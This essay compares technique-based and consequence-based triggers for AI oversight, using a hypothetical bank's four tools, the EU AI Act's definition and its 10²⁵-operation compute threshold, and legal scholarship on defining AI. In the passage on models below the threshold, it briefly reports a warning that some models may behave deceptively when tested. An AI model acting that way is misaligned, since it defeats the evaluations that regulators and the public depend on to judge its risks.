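# Should AI oversight be triggered by technique or by consequences?

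## What sets off oversight: a tool's technique or its effects

Organisations that let software make or support their decisions usually have rules for checking it. A bank may have a second team test a credit model before lending staff rely on it. A government may require its agencies to assess how an AI system could affect the people it is used on. Such a set of rules is an oversight regime, whether it is a law, a supervisor's guidance or a firm's own policy. The test that decides what the rules apply to is the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, use the word for whatever brings an AI developer's legal duties into force; lawyers more often speak of a rule's scope.

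An oversight regime needs a trigger because reviewers are scarce. Risk.net, a trade publication, surveyed 44 banks for *Model Risk* (2026). Some manage between 25 and 74 models, meaning quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, while one of the largest US banks has between 2,500 and 4,999. In a survey by ProSight (2026), a financial-industry association, respondents at banks of all sizes said they had too few people for the work. A bank's model count includes only tools that have already passed a trigger. Most of ProSight's respondents (72%) list their other analytical tools separately, so their total number of tools is higher.

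Triggers come in two main kinds. A technical trigger depends on how a tool works or how its makers built it, such as whether it counts as a "model" or as "AI", or how many arithmetic operations went into training it. A consequence trigger depends on what people use the tool for and how much harm its failure or misuse could do. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, make much the same distinction between "tech-specific" rules, which govern particular technical implementations, and "tech-neutral" rules, which govern activities and their consequences. Ball and Ramakrishnan want a trigger based on the size of the developer instead. Statutes often mix technical and consequence triggers. Aspen Digital, in a handbook on legal definitions of AI, observes that a law's definition of AI may have less effect on what the law covers than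 the terms used alongside it, such as "high-risk system" or "consequential decision".

### One bank, four tools

A hypothetical bank uses four tools. Tool A is a spreadsheet that adds up forecasts from the branches, and the bank uses the total as its loan-loss reserve, the money it sets aside for loans it doesn't expect to be repaid. Tool B is a credit score for small loans, which a statistician fitted to past repayment records. Tool C is a program with fixed rules that releases a payment if the supplier is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit. Tool D is a language model that drafts internal memos, which staff read and correct before sending them.

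If this bank used a purely technical trigger, it would review every tool that makes estimates from data or has learned from data. That would include the credit score and the memo writer. It would not include the spreadsheet, which only adds, or the payment program, which only follows instructions.

A purely consequence-based trigger would require review of every tool whose failure could badly misstate the bank's accounts or lose it a large sum. It would cover the spreadsheet, because a formula that stops two rows short would omit two branches from the reserve and make the bank look healthier than it is. It would also cover the payment program, since a wrong limit could send money out before anyone checks. It would not cover the credit score unless the bank makes very many small loans, because a flaw costs the bank only a little on each one. Nor would it cover the tool that writes memos, since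 a clumsy memo costs the bank almost nothing.

| Tool | How it works | What a failure could do | Technical trigger | Consequence trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reserve spreadsheet | Adds up branch forecasts | Misstate the bank's accounts | Missed | Caught |
| B. Credit score | Statistical estimate from repayment records | Wrong refusals; small losses per loan | Caught | Depends on whose harm counts |
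| C. Payment program | Fixed rules written by people | Pay out large sums wrongly | Missed | Caught |
| D. Memo writer | Language model | Produce a poor memo | Caught, if the test covers generative AI | Missed while staff only draft with it |

The example is designed so that the two triggers give different results for almost every tool. In a real bank, many tools are both statistical and important, so the triggers would often give the same result. For loan-loss reserves, 88% of ProSight's respondents place their highest-risk models in the process that estimates expected credit losses. At many banks, then, a model does some of the high-stakes work that a spreadsheet does in the invented bank.

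Two entries in the table are less settled than the others. One is the credit score, because whether it is consequential depends on whose losses the regime counts. The trigger above covers only the bank's losses, but an applicant wrongly refused a loan may suffer far more than the bank does. Wang and colleagues group credit scoring with hiring and tenant screening as uses that raise the same worries about fairness and accountability. If the test also covered harm to customers, the credit score would qualify as consequential.

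Whether a technical test covers the memo writer depends on the test's wording. A test that applies to any "AI" tool would cover it. But the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US bank regulators in April 2026, excludes generative AI, simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software, so of the four tools only the credit score clearly falls under it. A test based on training compute would apply to the company that trained the language model, not to the bank. Under a consequence trigger, the memo writer's status can change even if its technique doesn't. Once a loan officer starts feeding it customer files and acting on its summaries, a failure could do real damage. Anyone who uses a consequence trigger therefore has to keep reassessing the harm a failure could do.

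### Coverage and intensity

An oversight regime has to decide whether to review a tool (coverage) and how strictly to review it (intensity). Many regimes decide coverage by the tool's technique and intensity by its consequences.

Under the US bank guidance, a bank first asks whether a tool is a model, which is a technical question. If it is, the bank then asks how material the model is, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's decisions and what the model is for. If a model is immaterial, the regulators accept that the bank may do little more than identify it, monitor it and watch for signs that it is becoming material.

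The US government's rules for its own agencies have the same structure. Agencies report their uses of AI, whatever the stakes, and the 2025 list contained 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). They marked 445 of those as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output is the principal basis for an outcome. For these uses, agencies must also report on testing before deployment, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals. Uses were therefore listed because of their technique, and about one in eight was selected for closer attention because of its consequences. But Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

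In daily practice, organisations record the distinction in two ways. They keep an inventory of the tools that fall under a regime, and they assign each tool on it a risk tier, which determines how intensively the tool is reviewed. More than three-quarters of the institutions in ProSight's survey review their top tier every year. About 30% never validate their lowest tier, meaning they never check whether those models perform as expected and where their limits lie.

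Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend a similar division of labour for the most powerful AI models. They would use training compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models for scrutiny, and would generally use closer evaluation to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

Because the coverage test comes first, a tool that fails it is never assessed for how intensive its oversight should be. Under a technical coverage test, the reserve spreadsheet could be the most material tool in the bank and still be excluded before anyone considered its materiality. US regulators expect a bank's ordinary risk management to cover whatever the guidance leaves out, but ProSight's figures suggest that this works unevenly. Among the institutions surveyed, 87% at least sometimes validate the AI systems they class as models, while 60% do no validation of those they class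 as non-model tools. Banks may be classing the tools that matter least as non-model, which would justify part of the gap, but the survey does not separate the effect of the label from the effect of the stakes.

### Two kinds of error

A trigger can miss a dangerous tool or burden a harmless one. In legal terms, as Schuett (2019) explains in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, a definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out cases it should include, and over-inclusive if it includes cases that don't need regulating given the regulation's objective. The objective matters because leaving out the credit score may be right for a regime meant to keep banks solvent, but is under-inclusive for one meant to protect borrowers.

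Wang and colleagues give examples of how a single technical test can miss harmful systems and cover harmless ones. A threshold of training compute may miss a bot that spreads misinformation, because such a bot needs little computing power, and may cover a harmless climate model, because it needs a great deal. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, a regime needs a test that follows harm more closely.

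Some arithmetic makes clear what such a test would have to follow. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a tool fails seriously, *L* the loss if it does, *r* the share of such failures that review would prevent, and *c* the yearly cost of review. Review pays for itself when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Say the payment program has one chance in a thousand of wrongly sending out $50 million, and review would prevent half of such failures. Review is then worth $25,000 a year. Say the memo writer has one chance in five of producing a blunder that costs $2,000 to put right. With the same *r*, review is worth $200. If review costs $10,000, the bank should review the payment program and leave the memo writer alone, even though the memo writer is two hundred times as likely to fail. (All these numbers are invented, and real values of *p* are very hard to come by.)

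A consequence trigger selects tools by *L*. A technical trigger in a bank selects them mainly by *p*, on the theory that tools with more assumptions and more complexity have more ways to be wrong; the US guidance treats both as raising a model's "inherent risk". For general-purpose AI models, the technical trigger also serves as a proxy for *L*. Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute tends to bring more capability, and that a more capable model can do more damage if misused and will have more people relying on it. Defenders of either trigger can therefore accept the inequality above. They disagree about which of its terms varies more from tool to tool and which a reviewer can observe.

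The two errors also differ in how easily a regime can correct them. It can put a harmless tool in the lowest tier, where it needs little review, but it has no tier for a dangerous tool that falls outside its scope. This is a reason to define the scope broadly and sort tools afterwards, but only up to a point, because even light reviews add up. In Risk.net's *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, banks complain of spending scarce resources on validating models of limited importance. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly worry that too broad a scope may draw the attention of AI regulators, who are already short of technical expertise, away from the worst risks.

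A trigger needs more than accuracy. Schuett also asks that a definition be precise, so that it is clear whether a case falls under it, and practicable, so that people can decide with little effort from information they normally have. The question "Does this tool learn from data?" meets these requirements fairly well. "Could this tool do serious harm?" sorts the four tools better but is harder to answer.

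### Review before use and response after harm

The discussion so far has assumed that review comes before use. A regime can instead make someone pay for the damage after a tool fails. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that bear on this choice: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what the system costs to administer.

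The case for checking in advance differs among the four tools. The bank's accountants know their spreadsheet far better than any supervisor could, which favours relying on the threat of liability. But a bank that has badly understated its reserve may have no money left to pay damages by the time the error is found, which favours checking in advance. Lawsuits are a weak safeguard against faulty credit scores, because an applicant may never learn that the score led to the refusal. For the memo writer, correcting errors afterwards is probably enough.

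Wang and colleagues accept that remedies after the fact may be inadequate where harm would be catastrophic or irreversible, and they count the chance to step in early among the attractions of technical rules. But early review can use only what is known at that stage. Heim and Koessler therefore want any first filter to be something regulators can measure easily and early, which in their view rules out, for now, both direct estimates of risk and tests of what a model can do. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues instead that governments should put more work into compensation and redress, because some harms appear only once people use a system, and a checklist cannot reliably cover them in advance.

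A consequence trigger can apply before any harm occurs. A bank applies one if it asks in January what a spreadsheet error would cost and has the spreadsheet checked before the March accounts. In law, though, consequence triggers often lead to action only after harm. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced AI. They found that prohibitions there address what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, and they concluded that enforcement has to wait for harm.

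Review "before use" also assumes that use begins at a particular moment, which for a product is its release. All four of the bank's tools stay inside the bank, so a rule that starts at release would never apply to them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this gap in laws and bills on advanced AI, where a developer may use its most capable systems for its own research without selling them to anyone. Such systems may also change continuously, with no new version to trigger another review. Most regimes for in-house tools therefore spread review over time. Under the US bank guidance, validation generally comes before a model's first use and monitoring continues afterwards. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before validation is complete if it applies suitable controls, such as limits on use.

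People who agree on all of this still disagree about which trigger to use, and they disagree on four questions. The first is whether tools that estimate or learn do more serious harm than tools that add up columns and follow rules. The second is whether anyone can define "model" or "AI" so that two reviewers would apply the definition in the same way, and then find all the tools it covers. The third is whether a firm can escape review more easily by changing how a tool works or by changing how it describes the tool's use. The fourth is whether anyone can judge how much harm a tool's failure would do before it fails, especially when the tool is a language model whose developer does not know what people will do with it.

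## The case for a technical trigger

A technical trigger lets a reviewer decide whether oversight applies without asking how a system will be used. At the invented bank, the reviewer can see how the credit score works by inspecting its weights and the repayment records behind them, before any loan officer sees a score. It is much harder to establish what the lending team will do with the score next year, because the reviewer has to ask people who may not have decided yet and who have a reason to play down its use.

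A company about to train a language model chooses the size of the model and the amount of text, so it can work out in advance whether a rule based on those figures will apply. *Defining Technologies of our Time*, the Aspen Digital handbook (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), notes that one reason the EU gives for counting computation is that the developer, at least, knows the number.

Learned tools also go wrong in ways that written rules don't. If the payment program releases money it should have held, a programmer can find the line of code responsible. But nobody wrote the rule that the credit score used to reject a particular applicant. With a large language model, even reading every parameter (the numbers that training adjusts) would not help much. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* points out that a single parameter may not stand for anything a person could name. Some learned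 tools also keep learning in use, so the same applicant could get one score in March and another in June, and a validation from March would no longer describe the tool in use.

Weitzel gives overconfidence as an example of a failure that comes with the technique. Many classifiers end with a step called softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. If a model gives three possible answers the scores 2, 1 and 0, softmax turns them into 67%, 24% and 9%. If the scores are 4, 2 and 0, the first answer gets 87%. The ranking is the same, and the model may have no more information than before, but a parole board reading the output would see a much firmer prediction. Finding the problem requires comparing the stated probabilities with what later happened, because a line-by-line check of the code would not reveal it.

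This is a good argument for testing learned tools differently from spreadsheets. Whether learned tools also have a greater need for review depends on how often each kind of tool fails and how much harm the failures cause.

The case for a technical trigger is more persuasive for general-purpose models. Adams and colleagues compare the move from narrow to general AI with the move from a calculator to a computer, because the range of outputs grows and developers find it harder to forecast what people will do with the product. Thousands of customers will decide what such a model is for, and most of their uses will look too small to need review. A trigger based on use could therefore produce thousands of partial assessments, or none, but no assessment of the model all these customers share. A technical trigger puts the duty on the firm that can change the model.

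Finally, a fixed test makes it easier for firms to tell whether the rules cover them. Weitzel says numerical tests in particular give developers clearer boundaries and lower legal risk. How far this applies to technical triggers in general depends on whether legislators define them in words or numbers.

### The EU's definition of an AI system

Most of the EU's AI Act of 2024 applies only to an "AI system", though a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Article 3(1) defines "AI system" in one sentence, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide into seven elements.

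| Element | How the guidelines explain it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine-based" | Runs on hardware and software; quantum and biological computers count | Almost nothing |
| "Varying levels of autonomy" | Can produce an output that no person exactly specified | Tools that people operate wholly by hand |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness" | Can learn while in use; the word "may" makes this optional | Nothing |
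| "Explicit or implicit objectives" | Has goals that a developer coded, or that its behaviour reveals | Almost nothing |
| "Infers" how to generate outputs | Comes from machine learning or from logic- and knowledge-based methods | Software that only carries out rules people wrote; some simple statistics |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Four broad types of output | Very little |
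| "Can influence physical or virtual environments" | Affects objects, data or digital spaces | Almost nothing |

Five of the seven elements exclude almost no systems. Weitzel remarks that the last one would exclude only a machine that didn't work. The type of output also doesn't indicate how dangerous a system is. Netflix makes recommendations, while a far more dangerous system that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend may make none.

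The technical trigger therefore depends almost entirely on inference, which the European Commission calls an "indispensable" condition. Inference here refers mainly to how developers build a system. A machine-learning system derives its method from data, as a spam filter does from emails that people have labelled. A logic- or knowledge-based system reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded. The Commission's example is an early medical expert system, which draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms using rules that doctors supplied.

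Including expert systems makes the boundary hard to draw, because people wrote those rules too. Recital 12, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes software that merely executes operations under rules that people alone defined. This excludes the bank's payment program, but the medical system still counts as AI, so the difference must lie in what each does with its rules. The payment program checks two conditions and acts, while the medical system chains rules together to reach a conclusion nobody entered. The guidelines don't specify how many rules the bank would have to chain before its payment program became AI.

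They do exclude four kinds of simple system. The first is tools that speed up established mathematical methods, such as a learned shortcut inside a weather simulation or a program that allocates satellite bandwidth. The second is basic data processing, which covers database queries, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards. The third is classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb that a programmer supplies, as in a chess program that looks several moves ahead and scores the positions. The fourth is simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

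Under these guidelines, the bank's reserve spreadsheet and payment program are clearly not AI systems and its memo writer clearly is, but its credit score is harder to classify. The statistician who built the score may well have used logistic regression, a long-established method that weighs facts about an applicant and converts the total into a probability. In the passage on mathematical optimisation, the European Commission lists linear and logistic regression among the methods that fall outside the definition. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), interprets that passage as excluding regression only when it helps some other calculation run faster. Under that interpretation, a regression that decides who gets a public benefit is still an AI system.

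The Act lists judging people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. Under amendments the European Parliament adopted in 2026, duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight will apply to these uses from December 2027. If the credit score isn't an AI system, none of these duties will apply to it, however many people lenders wrongly turn down because of it.

Lawyers at Linklaters, in Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, suspect that uncertainty about what counts as AI matters little in practice. They reason that the heavy duties fall on a few narrow categories of use, and that the technology these uses need will often be sophisticated enough to count as AI under any reading of the definition. That seems right for face recognition, but credit scoring is also heavily regulated, and an old, simple technique works well for it.

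The reasons for the exclusions are also a problem. The European Commission treats many years of use as one sign that a system does only basic processing. It also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. ICCL objects to both, and the objection is sound if the trigger is supposed to be technical. A method's age describes its history rather than how it works, so the same regression could move out of scope simply by staying in use. Performance is no better as a test, since a poor model in an important job may need review more than a good one. The guidelines also list "search and optimisation methods" among the knowledge-based techniques that make a system AI, but exclude the chess program, which works by search. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) takes the underlying idea to be that the definition covers complex rules but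 not basic ones, and finds the reasoning unclear.

None of this binds a court, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading. The European Commission says that nobody can draw up an exhaustive list of what counts as AI or apply the definition mechanically. A bank that wants to know today whether its regression counts as AI has to take legal advice, so the definition offers less certainty than a technical trigger is supposed to provide.

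### How other legal definitions compare

The EU's difficulties are common. For an article in the *Wayne Law Review*, Weitzel collected 100 policy texts from 62 countries and international bodies, using news reports, tracking services, law-firm alerts and searches by country. He coded each word of the definitions by hand and grouped the words into themes. Autonomy or decision-making appears in 54 texts, learning or adapting in 46, imitation of human abilities in 36 and inference in 31. Only 17 name a particular technique, such as neural networks.

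He found that a quarter of the jurisdictions use a definition that would cover a pocket calculator. Another 32 of the hundred texts have no definition.

The second figure is less serious than it seems, because many of the texts are strategies and declarations, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which impose no duties and so need no trigger. But Weitzel also found binding laws without a definition. The calculator figure depends on one lawyer's reading of what each text would cover, and a court might read the same words more sensibly. Weitzel also set out to include only measures that governments had enacted or adopted, but his appendix contains bills, including Canada's C-27.

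He harshly criticizes the EU's definition, which he thinks counts both Minecraft and Microsoft Word as AI. He argues that excluding tools that merely calculate would not help, because the most advanced AI also runs on basic arithmetic. He is right about the operations, but a definition can still distinguish a calculator, whose rules an engineer wrote, from a neural network, whose weights came from data. This distinction is hard to apply only to tools that fall in between, such as expert systems and regressions.

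*How VADER is your AI?* (Bezerra, Brownlee and colleagues, 2024) grades definitions of AI against six requirements. A definition should favour no particular technology, use unambiguous terms, avoid subjective notions such as cognition, leave out work from other fields, leave out ordinary software, and include every AI technique. A definition that favours a technology, or includes other fields or ordinary software, gets the worst grade, "critical risk". One that fails one of the other requirements gets "revision needed".

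Bezerra and colleagues applied this test to six definitions: two from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries whose wording many legislators borrow, and one each from the EU's Act and from bills in the United States, Britain and Brazil. None passed; they rated five a critical risk and found that the EU's needed revision. The OECD's 2019 wording, which covers any machine-based system that makes decisions influencing its surroundings, would include a thermostat and even the governor that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The EU's definition did better because Recital 12 names the techniques that count, though Bezerra and colleagues think it names too few.

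This assessment is strict, since a single failure decides the grade, and the people who wrote the test also graded it. It is also slightly unfair to the American bill, which was meant to cover automated decisions of any kind but was marked down for covering software that isn't AI. More interestingly, the requirements are in tension. Bezerra and colleagues usually recommend adding a list of techniques found only in AI, but such a list goes out of date, which is why they also ask for neutrality between technologies.

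Weitzel gives an example of how quickly a technical definition can become outdated. A law on abusive images written around generative adversarial networks, the leading image-generation method of 2018, would have missed the diffusion models that had replaced them by 2024. He concludes that no single definition will work everywhere and that legislators should choose which way to err. He would accept a definition that covers too much for autonomous weapons and one that covers too little for telemarketing. This is sensible advice, but it means using consequences to decide how broad a technical trigger should be.

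### Counting computation instead

A number avoids arguments about what "infer" means. For large language models the usual choice is training compute, for which there is a standard estimate:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes roughly four more.

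Take two invented models that learn from the same 15 trillion tokens. The smaller has 70 billion parameters:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

The larger has 400 billion:

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

The EU's threshold falls between the two models. The AI Act, as it stood on 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model then counts as posing "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The larger model exceeds the threshold by a factor of 3.6. The smaller one is below it, but its developer could cross it without adding parameters by training on about 24 trillion tokens.

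The compute threshold applies only to general-purpose models, and the Commission considers the kind of output a model produces as well as its training compute when deciding whether it is general-purpose. Adams and colleagues report that the Commission's guidance treats a model as too narrow if it only transcribes speech, sharpens images or generates music, even if its training compute is high. Applying the threshold therefore first requires some judgement about the model's range of possible uses.

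American rules have set different compute thresholds, and several states now have their own. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, officials planned to require reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. That thousandfold gap reflects the fact that a model of DNA can be dangerous at a size where a chatbot is harmless, so compute can stand in for danger only among models of a similar kind.

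A developer can check the figure from its own records, but outsiders have a much harder time. By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI training, had identified 33 models that it thought were above 10²⁵. It rated its estimate as high-precision for only nine of them, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵, and as speculative for ten. It could not confidently place another 22 models above or below 10²⁵. A regulator would need a right to see training records, or would have to take developers at their word. Weitzel notes that when the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a very low training cost for one of its models, some observers didn't believe it.

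### Does compute still track capability?

Heim and Koessler's case for a compute threshold links computation to capability and capability to risk. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, disputed both links in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the thresholds then in use were shortsighted and likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

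Some of the best evidence on the first step comes from Epoch AI's attempts to fill in missing compute figures. When a developer had published too little, Epoch's researchers estimated a model's compute from its scores on standard tests. They tested this method by hiding the known compute of several models and estimating it from the scores. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The models' compute varied by more than a factor of fifty, so the relationship between compute and test scores is fairly strong.

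However, test scores predict training compute too loosely to show which side of the threshold a nearby model falls on. One member of Meta's Llama 3 family took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, exactly as many as the smaller invented model, but the estimate from its test scores was 2.0 × 10²⁵. That estimate would have put it above the EU's threshold, when it was actually below.

Another limitation of the method is that Epoch AI estimated the compute of some well-known models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, from their test scores, so nobody can use those estimates to show that compute predicts test scores. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that many people found GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model from February 2025, disappointing. Some took this as proof that extra training compute no longer produced worthwhile gains. But Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-4.5 is only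 1.7 times its estimate for GPT-4o, which is less than the method's average error, so the comparison can't support that conclusion.

Three developments weaken the link between compute and capability in ways that a better estimate would not repair.

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, so newer models can match older ones while staying below a fixed compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 appeared at the end of 2024 with a reported training cost of about $5.5 million, and Weitzel cites results in which it beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at mathematics and coding. Both of those models are on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but DeepSeek-V3 isn't. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability each year (an invented rate). If a model needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a competitor could match it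 two years later with 0.9 × 10²⁵ and fall below the threshold.

Distillation is another difficult case for a threshold based on training. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student gains much of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost. If a regulator counts only the student's own training, the student will fall well below the threshold. Counting the teacher's training as well would put almost every student of a large model above it, including weak ones. Weitzel thinks every quantitative rule will have to address such cases.

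The third is computation at run time. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have improved results by letting a model work through a problem at length before it answers. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens and a hundred times as many to write 100,000. With the larger number of tokens, the model may solve a problem that it otherwise couldn't, even though its training compute is the same. For this reason, Epoch AI gave up estimating the compute of such "reasoning" models from their scores.

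It still concluded that o1, its successor o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were probably above 10²⁵, because their developers had most likely built them on large models already above that threshold. The small versions, such as o3-mini, were probably below it. As of 2025, then, run-time computation had not moved the leading models below the EU's threshold, but it had made some of the models below it a good deal more capable.

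### Too many models, or the wrong ones

Heim and Koessler answer most of these objections by arguing that compute should serve only as a first filter, for which a rough proxy is enough. If compute can reliably distinguish models that differ by a factor of ten, it can separate a leading model from a hobbyist's, and errors near the threshold lead at most to an unnecessary review.

Unnecessary reviews add up as the industry grows. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that, if past trends continued, about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold, by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. The first, xAI's Grok-3, had appeared in February 2025. Depending on investment, the 2027 figure ranges from about 10 in the low scenario to about 80 in the high one. The projection leaves out models that never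 became public and counts all variants of one training run as a single model, so a regulator could face more. Epoch AI concluded that any rule based on a compute threshold must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

So far, the EU has done neither very visibly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, supported a revision along with a way for developers to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The threshold in the Act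 was still 10²⁵ that July.

Whether the compute threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose, which helps explain the indecision over it. It should rise if the aim is to watch the leading models, because their developers use more compute every year, but fall if the aim is to catch every model able to do a certain kind of damage, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for that ability. Under Article 51, the Commission must take account of "algorithmic improvements", which argue for a lower threshold, and keep the thresholds in step with "the state of the art", which argues for a higher one. A legislature has to choose between these aims before anyone can say whether 10²⁵ is out of date.

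The filter argument doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold, because they never reach the closer evaluation. These can include distilled models, efficient models and small models that use a lot of compute at inference.

The AI Act has a partial remedy, since Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model below the compute threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model. The criteria include how many people use the model. Adams and colleagues doubt that even a flexible regulator can keep pace, and warn that some developers may not test their models adequately and that some models may behave deceptively when tested. An advantage of compute is that counting the operations used to train a model doesn't depend on how the model behaves. But to designate a small model, officials need to know what it can do and how widely people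 rely on it, and they can't determine either from its training compute.

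## The case for a trigger based on use and impact

Supporters of a consequence trigger start from the harm a rule should prevent. A family turned down for a flat loses the same home whether the landlord used a neural network or a points table, so they think both tools should bring the same duties. They also think questions about use are easier to answer than questions about technique. A bank may need a lawyer to find out whether its credit-scoring tool is an AI system, but its lending staff know that the tool helps decide who gets a loan.

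### Schuett's argument against "AI" as a legal term

Schuett makes the legal version of this argument. He says a definition should be understandable and flexible enough for new technology, in addition to meeting the four requirements already described (not too broad, not too narrow, precise and practicable). Some of these requirements have legal force. The EU's principle of proportionality rules out definitions that are too broad, and EU legal certainty and the US doctrine against vague statutes require definitions to be precise and understandable. Practicability and flexibility are only good legislative practice.

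He then tests existing definitions of AI from computer scientists, legal scholars and governments. They cover too much, including programs that play games, and some also cover too little. If AI means a machine that achieves its goals, a self-driving car that can't reliably recognise pedestrians isn't AI, although it is more dangerous than one that can. The definitions are also vague, because many explain machine intelligence by comparison with human intelligence, which isn't well defined either. He grants that they are flexible, since some have lasted for decades.

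Schuett doubts that a better-worded definition of AI would help, because people use "AI" for systems with very different risks, and any definition faithful to that usage will include harmless ones. He answers the objection that courts routinely cope with vague words by arguing that vagueness comes in degrees and that leaving the term to judges only hands them the same problem.

This argument is persuasive against a law whose only test is "AI", but weaker against one that uses "AI" as an outer boundary and then narrows it. Schuett read the EU's 2021 draft in the second way when he revised his paper. He called the term an "empty shell" because the annexes listing techniques and uses determined what the draft regulated. The final Act dropped the list of techniques, so the definition matters more now than it did in the draft.

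He proposes that lawmakers replace the term "AI" with what causes the risk: how developers build a system, what people use it for, or what it can do. He judges each against the six requirements.

| Requirement | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't cover too much | No | Yes | No |
| Doesn't cover too little | No | No | No |
| Precise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
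| Practicable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

These verdicts are subjective, as he says. One is that a trigger based on applications covers too little because systems used in the same setting carry different risks, but that is a reason to think it covers too much. A better reason for his verdict would be that a list of applications leaves out uses nobody thought of.

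Because no single element passes every test, Schuett recommends combining them. His example is a regulation that applies to facial recognition, for law enforcement, based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Although people who want to regulate uses often favour his argument, his own trigger still includes a technique. Each added condition also narrows the scope, so combining the elements worsens the one failing all three share, which is that they miss systems that should be covered. His example would not cover police who used a face-recognition system built by another method.

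### Regulating conduct instead of machines

Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, go further than Schuett. They argue that nobody, including experts, has produced a decent definition of robots or AI, and that laws written to cover one thing have already covered others by accident. Some US laws define a car's driver by where a person sits, so Casey and Lemley worry that somebody in the front seat of a self-driving truck could be liable if it runs people over (Insurance Journal, 2019). They prefer rules against unsafe driving to rules about which cars are robots.

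Where the law can't avoid the distinction, Casey and Lemley want it drawn case by case using six functional criteria, and they think courts are generally better placed to do this than legislators. That works well after a crash, but it is much less useful to a bank that must decide in advance which of its thousands of models to validate and can't wait for a judgment on each. Their fallback, that regulators should write any definitions the law needs and treat them as temporary, suits such a bank better.

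Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology who advised on the EU's AI Act, objected in 2022 to calls to limit its definition to "complex" machine learning. According to the Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson comments on potential implications of AI definition*, she feared that a narrow definition would leave some systems without oversight, and warned that an over-broad one might push companies and governments towards the second-best or third-best system. Both concerns arise because, if duties depend on technique, a firm has a reason to choose its technique for legal convenience rather than for the job. The final Act satisfied her, and in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025) she calls it "rock-solid".

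Lawyers made a similar case long before the current debate, under the name of technology neutrality. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) says the principle should ensure equal treatment for technologies with equivalent effects and spare legislators from rewriting the law whenever technology changes. New York's ban on deepfakes illustrates the second aim. As MultiState's *What Is AI?* explains, legislators there extended an existing law on intimate images to any image "created or altered by digitization", so they didn't have to define AI. The wording avoids the problem Weitzel described because it doesn't depend on how someone made the image.

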